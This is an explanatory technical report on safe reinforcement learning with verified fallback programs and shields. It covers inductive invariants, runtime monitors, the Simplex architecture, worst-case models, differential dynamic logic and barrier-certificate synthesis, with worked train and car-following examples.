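# Reinforcement Learning with Verified Fallback Programs and Shields

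## How a verified program keeps a neural policy safe

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a controller learns by trial and error. The method has produced neural networks that beat the best human players at Go, and engineers now apply it to driving, manufacturing and healthcare. These networks often perform very well, but large ones are extremely hard to analyse, and a controller makes errors while it learns. Good average performance is not enough when an error can wreck a machine or hurt somebody.

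Some designs pair the network with a second controller, a short program that engineers have formally verified by proving mathematically how it behaves in every situation their model covers. Before each action, a test checks whether the program could still keep the system out of danger after the network's proposed action. If it could, the system takes that action, and otherwise the program takes control.

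Papers use different names for the parts of this design. In this report, the neural policy is the network, the fallback program is the verified program, and the monitor is the test. The monitor and the fallback program together form a shield, though some papers use that word for the fallback program alone. The neural policy and the shield together form the shielded policy. An intervention is a time step at which the shield replaces the network's action.

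### Learning by trial and error

At every time step the system is in some state, such as a train's position and speed. A policy maps the observed state to an action, such as braking or accelerating. The action moves the system to a new state and earns a reward, which is a numerical score. An episode is a run from a starting state to some end point. After a batch of episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. To discover better behaviour, the learner must explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

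*Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* (Anderson, 2023) describes training as a sequence of policies, each of which runs in the environment to collect data for the next. Safe exploration means that every policy in the sequence is safe. An unsafe intermediate policy does no harm in a simulator but can do harm on a real machine, so a network that trains on a real machine needs to be safe from its first policy onward.

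One way to discourage dangerous actions is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something dangerous happens. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot violated the safety limit heavily, while with a weight of 5 it avoided violations but never learned to earn any reward. Even a well-chosen penalty doesn't prevent the network from taking a dangerous action.

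### Unsafe states, the worst-case model and the invariant

A safety guarantee requires precise definitions of what must never happen and how the environment can behave. The definitions below follow *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020).

The unsafe states are a set U of states that the system must never enter, such as those where a train is past its stopping point or a robot arm is in the space where a person stands. The worst-case model is a function P# that takes a state s and an action a and gives the set P#(s, a) of next states that the model allows. It contains no probabilities, so a gust of wind that comes once in a million steps counts as much as still air. P#(s, a) must include every next state that has a positive probability in reality, and it usually includes others as well.

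A policy is safe if no chain of steps that the worst-case model allows, beginning in any starting state, ever reaches U. Checking this directly would mean following the system for an unlimited number of steps. Verification tools avoid that with an inductive invariant. Write S₀ for the set of starting states, g for the fallback program and φ for the invariant. Then φ is a set of states that meets three conditions:

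1. Every starting state lies in φ, or S₀ ⊆ φ.
2. No unsafe state lies in φ, or φ ∩ U = ∅.
3. The fallback program never leaves φ: for every state s in φ, P#(s, g(s)) ⊆ φ.

The proof is feasible because the third condition concerns only a single step. If one step from anywhere in φ always ends in φ, so does any number of steps. An engineer can write the fallback program and its invariant by hand. Some methods synthesize both from a trained network, and Anderson and colleagues' system, REVEL, revises them repeatedly during training.

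### The rule and its proof

Write f for the neural policy. The shielded policy h is then

h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and h(s) = g(s) otherwise.

The shield computes every next state that the worst-case model allows after the network's proposed action. If all of these states lie in the invariant, the shield executes that action. Otherwise, it executes the fallback program's action.

A system under h never enters an unsafe state, whatever f is. The proof is by induction over time steps. By condition 1, the system starts in φ. Suppose the state s at some step is in φ. If the network's action passes the test, the next state is in P#(s, f(s)), which the test has shown to lie entirely in φ. If the action fails, the fallback program acts instead, and the next state is in φ by condition 3. The system therefore stays in φ at every step, and by condition 2, φ contains no unsafe state.

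This argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds before, during and after training, and it would hold even if an attacker had tampered with the network. The proof covers the fallback program, not the network. The monitor checks only one action in one state, which is a far smaller task than checking every action the network might produce in every state. The only requirement is that the monitor check the action that will go to the motors, after the learning algorithm has added any random noise for exploration.

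Verifying the network itself would be more direct, and it can work for small networks. But it is currently far too slow to do during training, because every update changes the weights and requires a new proof. Anderson and colleagues tried the state-of-the-art verification tools of 2020 on networks from their own benchmarks, and none could verify a single network within half an hour.

The test needs to check only one step ahead because of how Anderson defines a monitor. An action is acceptable if, after taking it, the system would stay safe with the fallback program in charge from then on. Safety over those later steps is already built into φ. The monitor can ignore what the network might do later, since it will test each of those actions when it comes.

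The theorem does not guarantee good performance. For example, a train that never leaves the station satisfies every condition above. If the monitor rejects every action the network outputs, the system runs only the fallback program, and actions that keep the system inside φ may still be useless for the task.

### A train that must stop before a point

The European Train Control System is a standard for running trains close together without collisions. At its most advanced level, a trackside controller radios each train a movement authority, a stretch of track within which it may move. Platzer and Quesel, in *European Train Control System*, proved that trains cannot collide if each one stays within its own authority and the authorities never overlap. That reduces the problem to one train and one point on the track. They also worked out exactly when a train has to start braking. Safety depends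 on this constraint, but the official specification does not state it.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compact version of this model. The train has position x and speed v and must not pass the point e, so states with x > e are unsafe. In each control cycle, the controller either accelerates at rate A or brakes at rate B, and it chooses again within T seconds. The fallback program simply brakes.

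A train at speed v that brakes at rate B needs v²/(2B) metres to stop. The invariant is therefore the set of states in which the stopping point lies no further than e:

x + v²/(2B) ≤ e.

The starting states satisfy this condition by assumption. Because v²/(2B) is never negative, the condition implies x ≤ e, which excludes the unsafe states. The train also keeps satisfying the condition while it brakes, because each metre it travels shortens its remaining braking distance by exactly one metre, so its stopping point doesn't change.

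The monitor's test follows from the general rule. Suppose the network outputs "accelerate". After t seconds the train has moved vt + At²/2 metres and its speed is v + At. The longer it accelerates, the further away its stopping point moves, so the worst case is a full cycle of T seconds. All possible next states lie in the invariant exactly when the remaining distance e − x is at least

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

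Suppose a train is travelling at v = 20 m/s, with T = 1 s, A = 1 m/s² and B = 2 m/s². If it brakes immediately, it stops in 20²/4 = 100 m. If it first accelerates for one second, it covers 20 + 0.5 = 20.5 m and reaches 21 m/s, then needs another 21²/4 = 110.25 m to stop. The network may therefore accelerate only if at least 20.5 + 110.25 = 130.75 m remain.

With 120 m left, the train is still safe because it could stop with 20 m to spare. Suppose it accelerates for a full cycle instead. One second later, it has 99.5 m left but needs 110.25 m to stop. No later decision can prevent it from overrunning the point, since even with full braking it passes at about 6.6 m/s. A monitor that checked only whether the next state is itself unsafe would allow the acceleration, because the unsafe state is still several seconds away.

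The shielded policy brakes instead. If the network goes on demanding acceleration, the next few seconds run like this:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance needed to accelerate (m) | Controller that acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 120 | 130.75 | fallback program |
| 1 | 18 | 101 | 108.75 | fallback program |
| 2 | 16 | 84 | 88.75 | fallback program |
| 3 | 14 | 69 | 70.75 | fallback program |
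| 4 | 12 | 56 | 54.75 | neural policy |

After four interventions the train is slow enough for the test to succeed, and the network has control again. Feng and colleagues suggest this arrangement for a learned controller that optimizes speed, energy use and passenger comfort.

The guarantee holds only if the train can brake at least as hard as the model assumes. Suppose wet rails cut the true braking rate to 1.5 m/s². A train at 20 m/s with 100 m left is inside the invariant, but it now needs 133 m to stop, so it would overrun despite the proof. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) notes that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model. Suppose instead that the brakes deliver 2.5 m/s². Accelerating would then be safe with at least 108.7 m left, but the monitor still requires 130.75 m. A shield that rejects safe actions in this way is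 called conservative, and here it reduces performance slightly by preventing the train from accelerating over those 22 m.

### Hard and statistical safety

The guarantee so far is hard, meaning that under the model no violations occur in any episode, during or after training. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning aims for a weaker guarantee. Anderson expresses both guarantees in one formula. Let an episode end as soon as the system enters an unsafe state, and let C(π) be the probability that an episode under policy π ends that way. The goal of safe reinforcement learning is then to find the policy with the highest expected return among those with C(π) ≤ δ, for some chosen δ. Verified reinforcement learning is the case δ = 0. With δ = 0.001, a training run of 100,000 episodes can have 100 accidents on average and still meet its specification.

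Constrained Policy Optimization, the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, is the standard example of statistical safety. The designer assigns a cost to undesirable events and sets a limit d on the expected total cost per episode, with later costs counting for less. At each update the algorithm looks for the policy with the best estimated reward among those that keep the estimated cost below d and stay close to the current policy. Closeness matters because the estimates come from data that the current policy collected, and they go stale as the new policy departs from it. Achiam and colleagues prove that after an idealized update the expected cost is at most

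d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

In this formula δ is the permitted distance between the old and new policies, γ is the discount factor that shrinks later costs, and ε measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change the expected cost in the worst state. The bound is loose, since the added term is about 1,400 times ε when γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. In the simulated tasks the algorithm did far better than the bound and kept the cost close to the limit through most of training. But the limit applies to the average cost, so a single episode can still exceed it.

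Anderson and colleagues compared shielded policies with two other algorithms on ten simulated control tasks. During training, Constrained Policy Optimization violated the safety requirement in eight of them, averaging 673 violations per run in an adaptive cruise control task, where a car must follow another without hitting it, and 9,906 in a pendulum task. DDPG, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also violated the requirement in eight tasks, even with an added penalty for violations. The comparison is a little unfair to Constrained Policy Optimization, which isn't designed to guarantee zero violations. The shielded policies also had worst-case models that the experimenters wrote by hand from the known physics of each task. Even so, the results show that an algorithm can keep fairly well to a limit on average cost and still violate the safety requirement thousands of times in a single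 training run.

Hard safety is the reasonable choice where one violation is intolerable and engineers can bound the system's behaviour tightly enough for a safe fallback to exist, as with trains on a closed track. It also suits cases where nobody has the data to estimate probabilities, because the worst-case model does not need them. However, it may be unattainable. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that shares the air with other aircraft. If the other aircraft may do anything, no action rules out a collision, so there is no invariant to prove. Similarly, a model in which sensors may always fail permits no useful behaviour.

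It is then more honest to aim for a small, stated risk. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that block an action only when its probability of leading to a violation exceeds a threshold. Such guarantees usually cover a limited period, such as a mission or the life of a battery, because even a tiny constant risk adds up over time. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per step is almost certain to occur within ten million steps. Statistical safety is also adequate where a violation is merely expensive, as when a robot wears out its joints.

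### The Simplex architecture

The idea of backing up a complicated controller with a simple one is older than deep learning, and comes from control engineering and a practical worry about software updates. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a factory whose researchers had found a better production process. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to change that code had stopped the whole plant.

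The usual protection against faults at the time was to run copies of the same program on several computers and let them vote. Sha and colleagues point out that voting does not work for upgrades. If a minority of the computers gets the new software, the majority outvotes it and the upgrade has no effect. If a majority gets it and it contains a bug, the system fails. Their alternative, the Simplex architecture, allows the controllers' outputs to differ as long as each controller keeps the plant within the same safety requirement. They divide the plant's states into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. A trusted safety controller takes over when the new software malfunctions. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant correction, and the audience was invited to rewrite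 the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the method to a deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing.

Sha later called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates it with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow bubble sort but cannot verify a much faster program. They run the fast program inside a wrapper that only lets it reorder the items, check that the result is in order, and fall back on bubble sort if the answer is late or wrong. The combination always sorts correctly, even if a person replaces the fast program. Control is harder because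 often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct. Simplex therefore checks where the command would lead and accepts it if the simple controller could still stabilize the system from there, which is an early form of the monitor's test. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software is backed by a controller with control laws from the Boeing 747. Trust in those laws came from more than 25 years of use rather than from a formal proof.

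In current papers on Simplex, the neural policy corresponds to the advanced controller, the fallback program to the baseline controller, and the monitor to the switching logic. φ corresponds to the recoverable region, the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe. Simplex needed two changes before it could be used for reinforcement learning. The first was to let the neural policy regain control. Phan, Grosu and colleagues note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional version, the baseline controller stays in charge forever once it has taken over. A network that lost control permanently after its first bad action would have little chance to learn better ones, so the rule above repeats its test at every step.

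According to Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume a verified baseline controller and correct switching logic. The induction still works under that assumption, but if φ fails condition 3 in even one state, the fallback program can take the system out of the invariant, and the argument then no longer rules out its reaching U.

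## Stating the safety requirement and the worst-case model

The proof in the previous section starts from a set of unsafe states U and a worst-case model P#. Engineers have to write both before they can verify a fallback program. As with the train's brakes, a model that is too optimistic makes the guarantee worthless, and one that is too pessimistic makes the shield conservative. Some error is unavoidable because, as Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex*, any model of a physical system deviates from the real world.

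### Variables and requirements

The state must contain every quantity that determines whether the system can still avoid danger, and position alone is rarely enough. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked but lethal at high speed. Other requirements concern acceleration or its rate of change, called jerk, because sudden jerks can injure people.

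Each such requirement makes the shield larger. Cano and colleagues place a car on a grid of positions and measure its motion by differences between successive positions. Two positions give a speed, three an acceleration and four a jerk, so a limit on the k-th difference involves k + 1 positions. The proposed next position is one of these, so the shield has to store only the last k positions, and they prove that fewer would not be enough. On a road with 100 positions, a speed limit thus involves 100 possible histories, an acceleration limit 10,000 and a jerk limit a million.

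Adding a requirement can also make a violation unavoidable from states that were previously safe. In the same example, the controller chooses how far the car moves and the environment adds a bounded disturbance. If the car only has to avoid the walls, it can stay safe from any interior point of a wide enough road. With an added acceleration limit, a car moving fast toward a nearby wall cannot brake in time without exceeding the limit.

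Engineers can sometimes choose a requirement that needs fewer assumptions. A proof that a robot avoids collisions usually has to assume how many obstacles there are and how they move. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint-Following in Ground Robots* (2019) instead treats safety as following a sequence of waypoints (points along a planned route). This makes the proof simpler and easier to reuse, but someone else must choose waypoints that keep the robot clear of obstacles.

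### Bounded and unlimited time

An inductive invariant guarantees safety for unlimited time. Some verification tools prove only that no violation occurs within a fixed number of steps, which can be enough for a task that ends. Anderson and colleagues used a bounded property of this kind in their experiments with REVEL, where episodes lasted at most 100 or 200 steps.

A monitor is dangerous if it looks ahead for less time than an accident takes to develop. The train that accelerated for one second with 120 m left would overrun about seven seconds later, even under full braking. A monitor that simulated only five seconds of braking would find no violation and allow the acceleration. The look-ahead must therefore extend to a state in which the system can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill.

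*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves a safety guarantee for a model of a car that follows another in a single motorway lane. The guarantee holds for trips of any length.

### Disturbances and other vehicles

Wind, friction and sensor errors affect the next state in ways that the controller cannot predict. The usual remedy is a bounded disturbance. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, write the rate of change of the state as

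ṡ = f(s, a) + d,

where f describes the known physics and d may take any value within fixed limits. In their lane-keeping task, d represents the curvature of the road. The verifier must show that the fallback program is safe for every permitted d, including sequences of values that an opponent might have chosen.

Zhu and colleagues assume that engineers can estimate tight limits on d by fitting a normal distribution to measurements. But a normal distribution has no largest value, so any cut-off leaves some probability outside it, and the hard guarantee then depends on a statistical one. A similar problem arises in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026). Its disturbances may follow any distribution with known bounds, but its sensor noise is Gaussian, so a reading can in principle be wrong by any amount, and no bounded set around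 it is certain to contain the true state.

A worst-case model must also limit how other vehicles can move. Prebet and colleagues let the other car choose any acceleration within its physical limits at any moment. The controlled car reacts at irregular intervals of at most T seconds, and only a minimum braking rate is guaranteed. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can and the rear car brakes only at its guaranteed minimum. Suppose both travel at 30 m/s, the front car can brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car is guaranteed to brake at only 5 m/s². The front car stops after 56.25 m and the rear car after 90 m, so the gap must exceed 33.75 m even if both brake at the same instant. This part of the gap would disappear if engineers could guarantee equal braking rates.

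### A train with uncertain brakes

The earlier train model assumed a braking rate of 2 m/s², so its proof did not apply to wet rails, which allowed only 1.5 m/s². Assuming 1.5 m/s² instead changes the invariant to x + v²/3 ≤ e, and the proof then covers both wet and dry rails.

The distance that the monitor requires before it allows acceleration is the stopping distance at the current speed plus an extra amount:

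v²/(2B) + (1 + A/B)(vT + AT²/2).

This is the earlier test with its terms rearranged. At v = 20 m/s, with A = 1 m/s² and T = 1 s, it gives the following distances.

| Guaranteed braking rate (m/s²) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Distance needed to accelerate (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 80 | 108.7 |
| 2 | 100 | 130.75 |
| 1.5 | 133.3 | 167.5 |
| 1 | 200 | 241 |

Lowering the guaranteed rate from 2 to 1.5 m/s² raises the required distance from 130.75 m to 167.5 m. On dry rails, the network can therefore no longer accelerate over 36.75 m where accelerating would have been safe.

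The loss continues up to the stopping point. With 100 m left, the invariant allows 20 m/s under the first model but only 17.3 m/s under the second. If a train enters the last 133.3 m at its top speed of 20 m/s and then goes as fast as the invariant permits, it reaches the stopping point in about 11.7 s under the first model and 13.3 s under the second, assuming a very short control cycle. The pessimistic model thus adds about 1.7 s to every stop, even when the brakes work perfectly. Feng and colleagues reduce this kind of loss by using measurements taken during operation to tighten the bounds, a method that falls under learned models.

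### Sines, Taylor polynomials and Euler steps

Automatic verifiers handle only certain kinds of arithmetic. Those in REVEL need linear expressions, and those of Zhu and colleagues need polynomials. The equations that describe physical systems are often neither linear nor polynomial. For example, gravity pulls an inverted pendulum over with a force proportional to sin η, where η is its angle from upright.

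Zhu and colleagues replace such terms with Taylor expansions, which are polynomials that match a function closely near one point. The cubic expansion of sin η is η − η³/6. At 30° it gives 0.4997 instead of 0.5, which hardly matters. At 90°, the limit in one of their pendulum tasks, it gives 0.925 instead of 1. This makes gravity too weak, so a proof that used the cubic without bounding its error would only cover a pendulum that is easier to balance than the real one.

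Anderson and colleagues avoid the problem by enclosing the function. They write one piecewise linear function that is never above the sine and another that is never below it, and the worst-case model allows every value in between. Between 0° and 90° the sine curves downward, so a straight line between two of its points lies below it and a tangent lies above it. With η in radians, this gives

2η/π ≤ sin η ≤ min(η, 1).

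At η = 1, or about 57°, the true sine is 0.841 and the enclosure runs from 0.637 to 1. Splitting the lower line at 45° and adding a tangent there narrows the enclosure to between 0.787 and 0.859, about a fifth of its former width. The proof covers the true sine with either enclosure, but using more pieces makes the shield less conservative and gives the verifier more cases to check.

Time raises a similar difficulty. Physical laws describe continuous change, while a digital controller acts at intervals. Zhu and colleagues turn the first into the second with Euler's method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant throughout a step of length t:

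s′ = s + f(s, a) · t.

A train that accelerates at 1 m/s² from 20 m/s travels 20.5 m in one second, but one Euler step gives 20 m. If the train brakes at 2 m/s² instead, it travels 19 m and the Euler step still gives 20 m, so the error can be optimistic or pessimistic. The error shrinks quickly as the step gets shorter. At the 0.01 s step that Zhu and colleagues use, it is only 0.05 mm per step for the accelerating train. They acknowledge that Euler's method can be a poor approximation when f is highly nonlinear, and mention more precise methods such as Runge–Kutta, which reduce the error but don't remove it.

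Engineers can close this gap by including the error in the model. If no component of the state has a second derivative larger than M during a step, the Euler step is off by at most Mt²/2 in each component. Widening every set P#(s, a) by that amount ensures that the set contains the exact state at the end of the step.

Even then, the proof covers only the sampled instants. A drone that flies at 20 m/s and updates its state every 0.1 s moves 2 m per step, so it could hit a wall 1 m thick even though no sampled state lies inside it.

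### Proofs in continuous time

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, avoids Euler steps altogether by letting engineers reason about the differential equations themselves. It describes a controller and its surroundings as a hybrid program, which mixes ordinary program instructions with continuous motion. The typical safety claim has the form

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe.

Init describes the starting states, Ctrl the decisions the controller may take, and Plant the physical motion until the next decision. The star means any number of repetitions. Square brackets around a program mean that the statement after them holds at the end of every possible run. The formula therefore means that a system starting in Init satisfies Safe however long it operates.

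For the train, Feng and colleagues fill in the parts as follows:

- Init: A, B and T are positive, and x + v²/(2B) ≤ e.
- Ctrl: set a to −B, or, if e − x is at least the distance needed to accelerate, set a to A.
- Plant: follow x′ = v and v′ = a for any time up to T, while v ≥ 0.
- Safe: x ≤ e.

Ctrl doesn't specify which action to take when both are available, so the proof covers every controller that picks only available actions. Plant may stop after any time up to T, so the formula covers irregular control cycles and every moment between two decisions. Covering those moments rules out the drone passing through the wall.

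Engineers prove such formulas in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover, by supplying an invariant that meets the same three conditions as before, with one round of Ctrl and Plant as the single step. When the differential equations have polynomial solutions, as here, a computer can in principle check these conditions without help. For harder equations, a person may have to guide the proof.

Feng and colleagues also require a proof that at least one action is available in every state of the invariant. Without this requirement, a controller whose tests always fail would satisfy the formula without controlling anything, because a run that fails a test in the program ends and no longer counts. The available action can serve as the fallback, which for the train is braking.

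A tool called ModelPlex then turns the verified model into a runtime test, an arithmetic formula that compares values before and after a decision. For the train, the formula is true if the position and speed are unchanged and the new acceleration is either −B, or A with enough distance left. ModelPlex also proves that Ctrl allows every decision that passes the test. The test may still reject some decisions that Ctrl allows if ModelPlex simplified the formula while deriving it.

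The proof also uses real numbers, whereas a computer rounds them. Prebet and colleagues describe VeriPhy, a tool that generates the monitoring code together with a proof that the code's machine arithmetic is correct.

### The first use in reinforcement learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) was the first paper to connect this kind of proof to a learning algorithm. Its method, justified speculative control, uses two tests from ModelPlex. The controller monitor checks whether Ctrl allows a proposed action, and the model monitor checks afterwards whether the observed motion agrees with Plant.

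At each step, the method applies the model monitor to the last transition. If the transition fits the model, the learner may choose only among actions that pass the controller monitor. Otherwise, it may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the learner visits is safe if the model describes the environment accurately.

Their experiment used a simulated adaptive cruise control task. The following car could brake, accelerate or keep its speed relative to the leader. The learner was not a neural network but Q-learning, an algorithm that stores an estimated return for every combination of state and action in a table. After training, Fulton and Platzer ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states, having excluded those from which even full braking would end in a crash. After 100,000 training steps, the results were:

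| Outcome | With the monitors | Ordinary Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | 10,492 |
| Loses the leader | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Follows steadily | 473 | 72 |

The monitors prevented every crash, as the theorem predicts, but the car lost the leader from 96% of the starting states. The paper's text reports fewer such cases with the monitors than without them, while its table shows more than five times as many. The safety requirement covered only collisions, so losing the leader didn't violate it, and Fulton and Platzer note that a car could satisfy their model by always increasing the distance. The experiment supports the safety claim but gives little idea of how much the monitors reduced performance, since ordinary Q-learning also failed to learn the task.

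In a second experiment, the simulator moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5%. The model did not allow this move, so the proof no longer applied. Even so, after 100,000 training steps, the monitored policy crashed from 5 starting states, compared with 10,561 for the ordinary policy.

Whether the learner should be free to take any action after a mismatch is debatable. Fulton and Platzer argue that a wrong model no longer justifies restricting the learner. But an action that was safe under a slightly wrong model is often a better guess than an arbitrary one. For example, braking is still a better guess when a train is on wet rails. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner, after a mismatch, for returning to states that the model describes. When the disturbance occurred with 50% probability, the number of starting states that led to crashes fell from 41 to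 34, which is too small a change to settle the question.

### How bad models reveal themselves

A model that is too pessimistic usually causes trouble before deployment, because no invariant exists. For example, if the train's brakes might deliver no force, no fallback program could protect a moving train. But a failed search for an invariant doesn't prove that the model is at fault. Zhu and colleagues search only among polynomials up to a chosen degree. For their pendulum and self-driving tasks, a search with degree 2 found nothing within two hours, while degree 4 succeeded in less than 25 seconds. It makes sense to try a richer form of invariant before relaxing the assumptions about the world.

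If an invariant does exist, an overly pessimistic model can make the fallback program act almost constantly, though here too the network may be the real cause. In Zhu and colleagues' oscillator task, the shield intervened 93,703 times in five million time steps, although the network alone had violated the requirement only 371 times. They found that 74% of the interventions had prevented a decision that was actually unsafe. Engineers who suspect their model is too pessimistic can make the same check by simulating what would have happened after each rejected action.

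An optimistic model is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier. The error becomes visible only when an observed transition falls outside the model, which a model monitor detects. Prebet and colleagues found this problem in a motorway simulator that did not match its own written specification. The action "brake" lowered the target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate to 15 m/s when told to brake. In early experiments, the simulator departed from the model so often that the model monitor would have switched the shield off in most states. They relaxed the monitor to check only whether the current state lay in the invariant. This kept the shield active, but the monitor could no longer detect physics that differed from the model.

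Detection can also come too late. On wet rails, every transition fits the train's original model as long as the train doesn't brake. If it starts braking at 20 m/s with 100 m left, its speed after one second is 18.5 m/s instead of 18 m/s, and the model monitor reports a mismatch. By then the train has 80.75 m left and needs 114 m to stop.

It is safer to start with several candidate models, as Fulton and Platzer do in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*. They allow only actions that are safe under all the remaining models, and discard any model that an observation contradicts. For the train, this means requiring 167.5 m until a measurement rules out wet rails.

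## Building and proving the fallback program from a trained network

A fallback program for a train is easy to write by hand because the train only has to brake. Writing one is much harder for a pole balanced on a moving cart, or for a platoon of eight cars whose state has 16 variables. Zhu and colleagues therefore build the program from the trained neural network. Their tool first fits a very simple program to the network's behaviour, then searches for an invariant that proves this program safe. If the search fails, the tool tries again with fewer starting states. Finally, it joins the resulting programs into one program with several branches.

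Zhu and colleagues assume that keeping a system safe takes a simpler controller than making it perform well. They cite earlier experiments in which a robot with a linear controller could stand up but could not learn to walk efficiently. A fallback program only has to keep the system out of danger, so they expect a linear rule to suffice even where a good policy needs a large network.

### Imitating the network

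The engineer begins with a template, which is a program with unknown numbers in it. For an inverted pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the template is

g(η, ω) = θ₁η + θ₂ω,

and the tool has to find θ₁ and θ₂. It uses the network as an oracle, meaning that it asks which action the network would take in a given state and never looks at the weights. The network's size therefore makes no difference to the proof, and the method works on networks that somebody else trained.

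To judge a choice of θ, the tool runs the program in a simulator and scores every state s that it visits. A safe state scores −(g(s) − f(s))², which penalizes the program for differing from the network's action f(s). An unsafe state scores a large negative constant. The tool simulates the program rather than the network because a small imitation error can lead to states that the network seldom visits, and the program has to act sensibly there too.

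The search starts from θ = 0. In each round it picks a random direction, simulates the program with θ shifted slightly one way and then the other, and moves θ towards the better score. For the pendulum it arrives at

g(η, ω) = −12.05η − 5.87ω.

A person can read this rule. If the pendulum leans right and is still falling right, both terms are negative, so the program pushes it back left.

Zhu and colleagues tried training the linear program directly, without a network, on a pendulum whose control action had to stay between −1 and 1. Neither reinforcement learning nor random search found a working program, despite much tuning, while imitating a trained network produced one quickly. This is only one task, but it gives a reason to train a network first, since the learning algorithms worked much better with networks than with two-parameter programs.

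None of this proves anything yet. The penalty covers only the runs that the tool happened to simulate.

### A polynomial that separates safe from unsafe states

The proof uses a barrier certificate, a method that Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, presented in 2004. A barrier certificate is a function E that gives every state a number. In the version that Zhu and colleagues use, it meets three conditions:

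1. E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
2. E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
3. E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′ in one step.

E starts at or below zero and never increases, so it can never reach the positive values that all unsafe states have. The invariant φ is the set of states with E(s) ≤ 0. If the model includes a disturbance, the third condition must hold for every value the disturbance may take.

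The third condition is stricter than necessary. For an invariant, E can rise and fall as long as it stays at or below zero once it gets there. But to express "if E(s) ≤ 0", the solver would have to multiply E by another unknown function, which would make the search much harder. The stricter condition keeps the search easy but misses some valid invariants.

The tool searches for E among polynomials up to a chosen degree, usually 4. A degree-4 polynomial in two state variables has 15 coefficients. The program's parameters are already known, so each condition is linear in the unknown coefficients of E. This is the practical reason for finding the program before the invariant.

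Each condition now requires some polynomial to be nonnegative (or positive) throughout some region. Checking that directly is hard, so the solver looks for a way of writing the polynomial in terms of squares, which are never negative. For example, one can prove that 3 − x is positive whenever x² ≤ 4 by writing

3 − x = ¼(4 − x²) + (x/2 − 1)² + 1.

The first term is not negative in the region, the second is a square, and the third is 1. Finding such an expression is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently. However, some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, so a failed search does not show that the fallback program is unsafe.

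More recent work often replaces the polynomial with a second neural network. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) motivates this choice by noting that a network can approximate any continuous function, and so any continuous barrier certificate. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A learner trains the network on sampled states with a loss that penalizes violations of the conditions. A verifier then uses the full model to search for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the samples and trains again. The engineer no longer has to choose a polynomial degree, but the verifier must now analyze a neural network, which using a simple polynomial avoids.

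### Covering the starting states piece by piece

Often no single linear program comes with a polynomial that covers all the starting states. Zhu and colleagues handle this with counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a loop in which a verifier's objections steer the search for a program:

1. The solver Z3 looks for a starting state that lies outside every invariant found so far. If there is none, the loop ends.
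2. The tool draws a box around that state, at first large enough to contain all the starting states.
3. It searches for a linear program that imitates the network and stays safe from the starting states in the box.
4. It searches for a barrier polynomial for this program and these starting states.
5. If the search fails, it halves the box and goes back to step 3. If it succeeds, it adds the program and its invariant as a new branch and goes back to step 1.

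Halving the box helps because E has to be nonpositive on fewer states and the program can specialize in one part of the state space. The resulting invariant is often larger than the box, so a few branches can cover everything.

Each branch of the finished program tests whether the state lies in its invariant and, if so, applies its own linear rule. Consider a program with two branches, whose invariants are φ₁ and φ₂. If the state is in φ₁, the first rule acts and the next state is also in φ₁. If the state is only in φ₂, the second rule acts and the next state is in φ₂. If that next state is also in φ₁, the first rule takes over. The system therefore never leaves the union of φ₁ and φ₂, so the union is an invariant of the combined program. If the loop ends, the union also contains every starting state.

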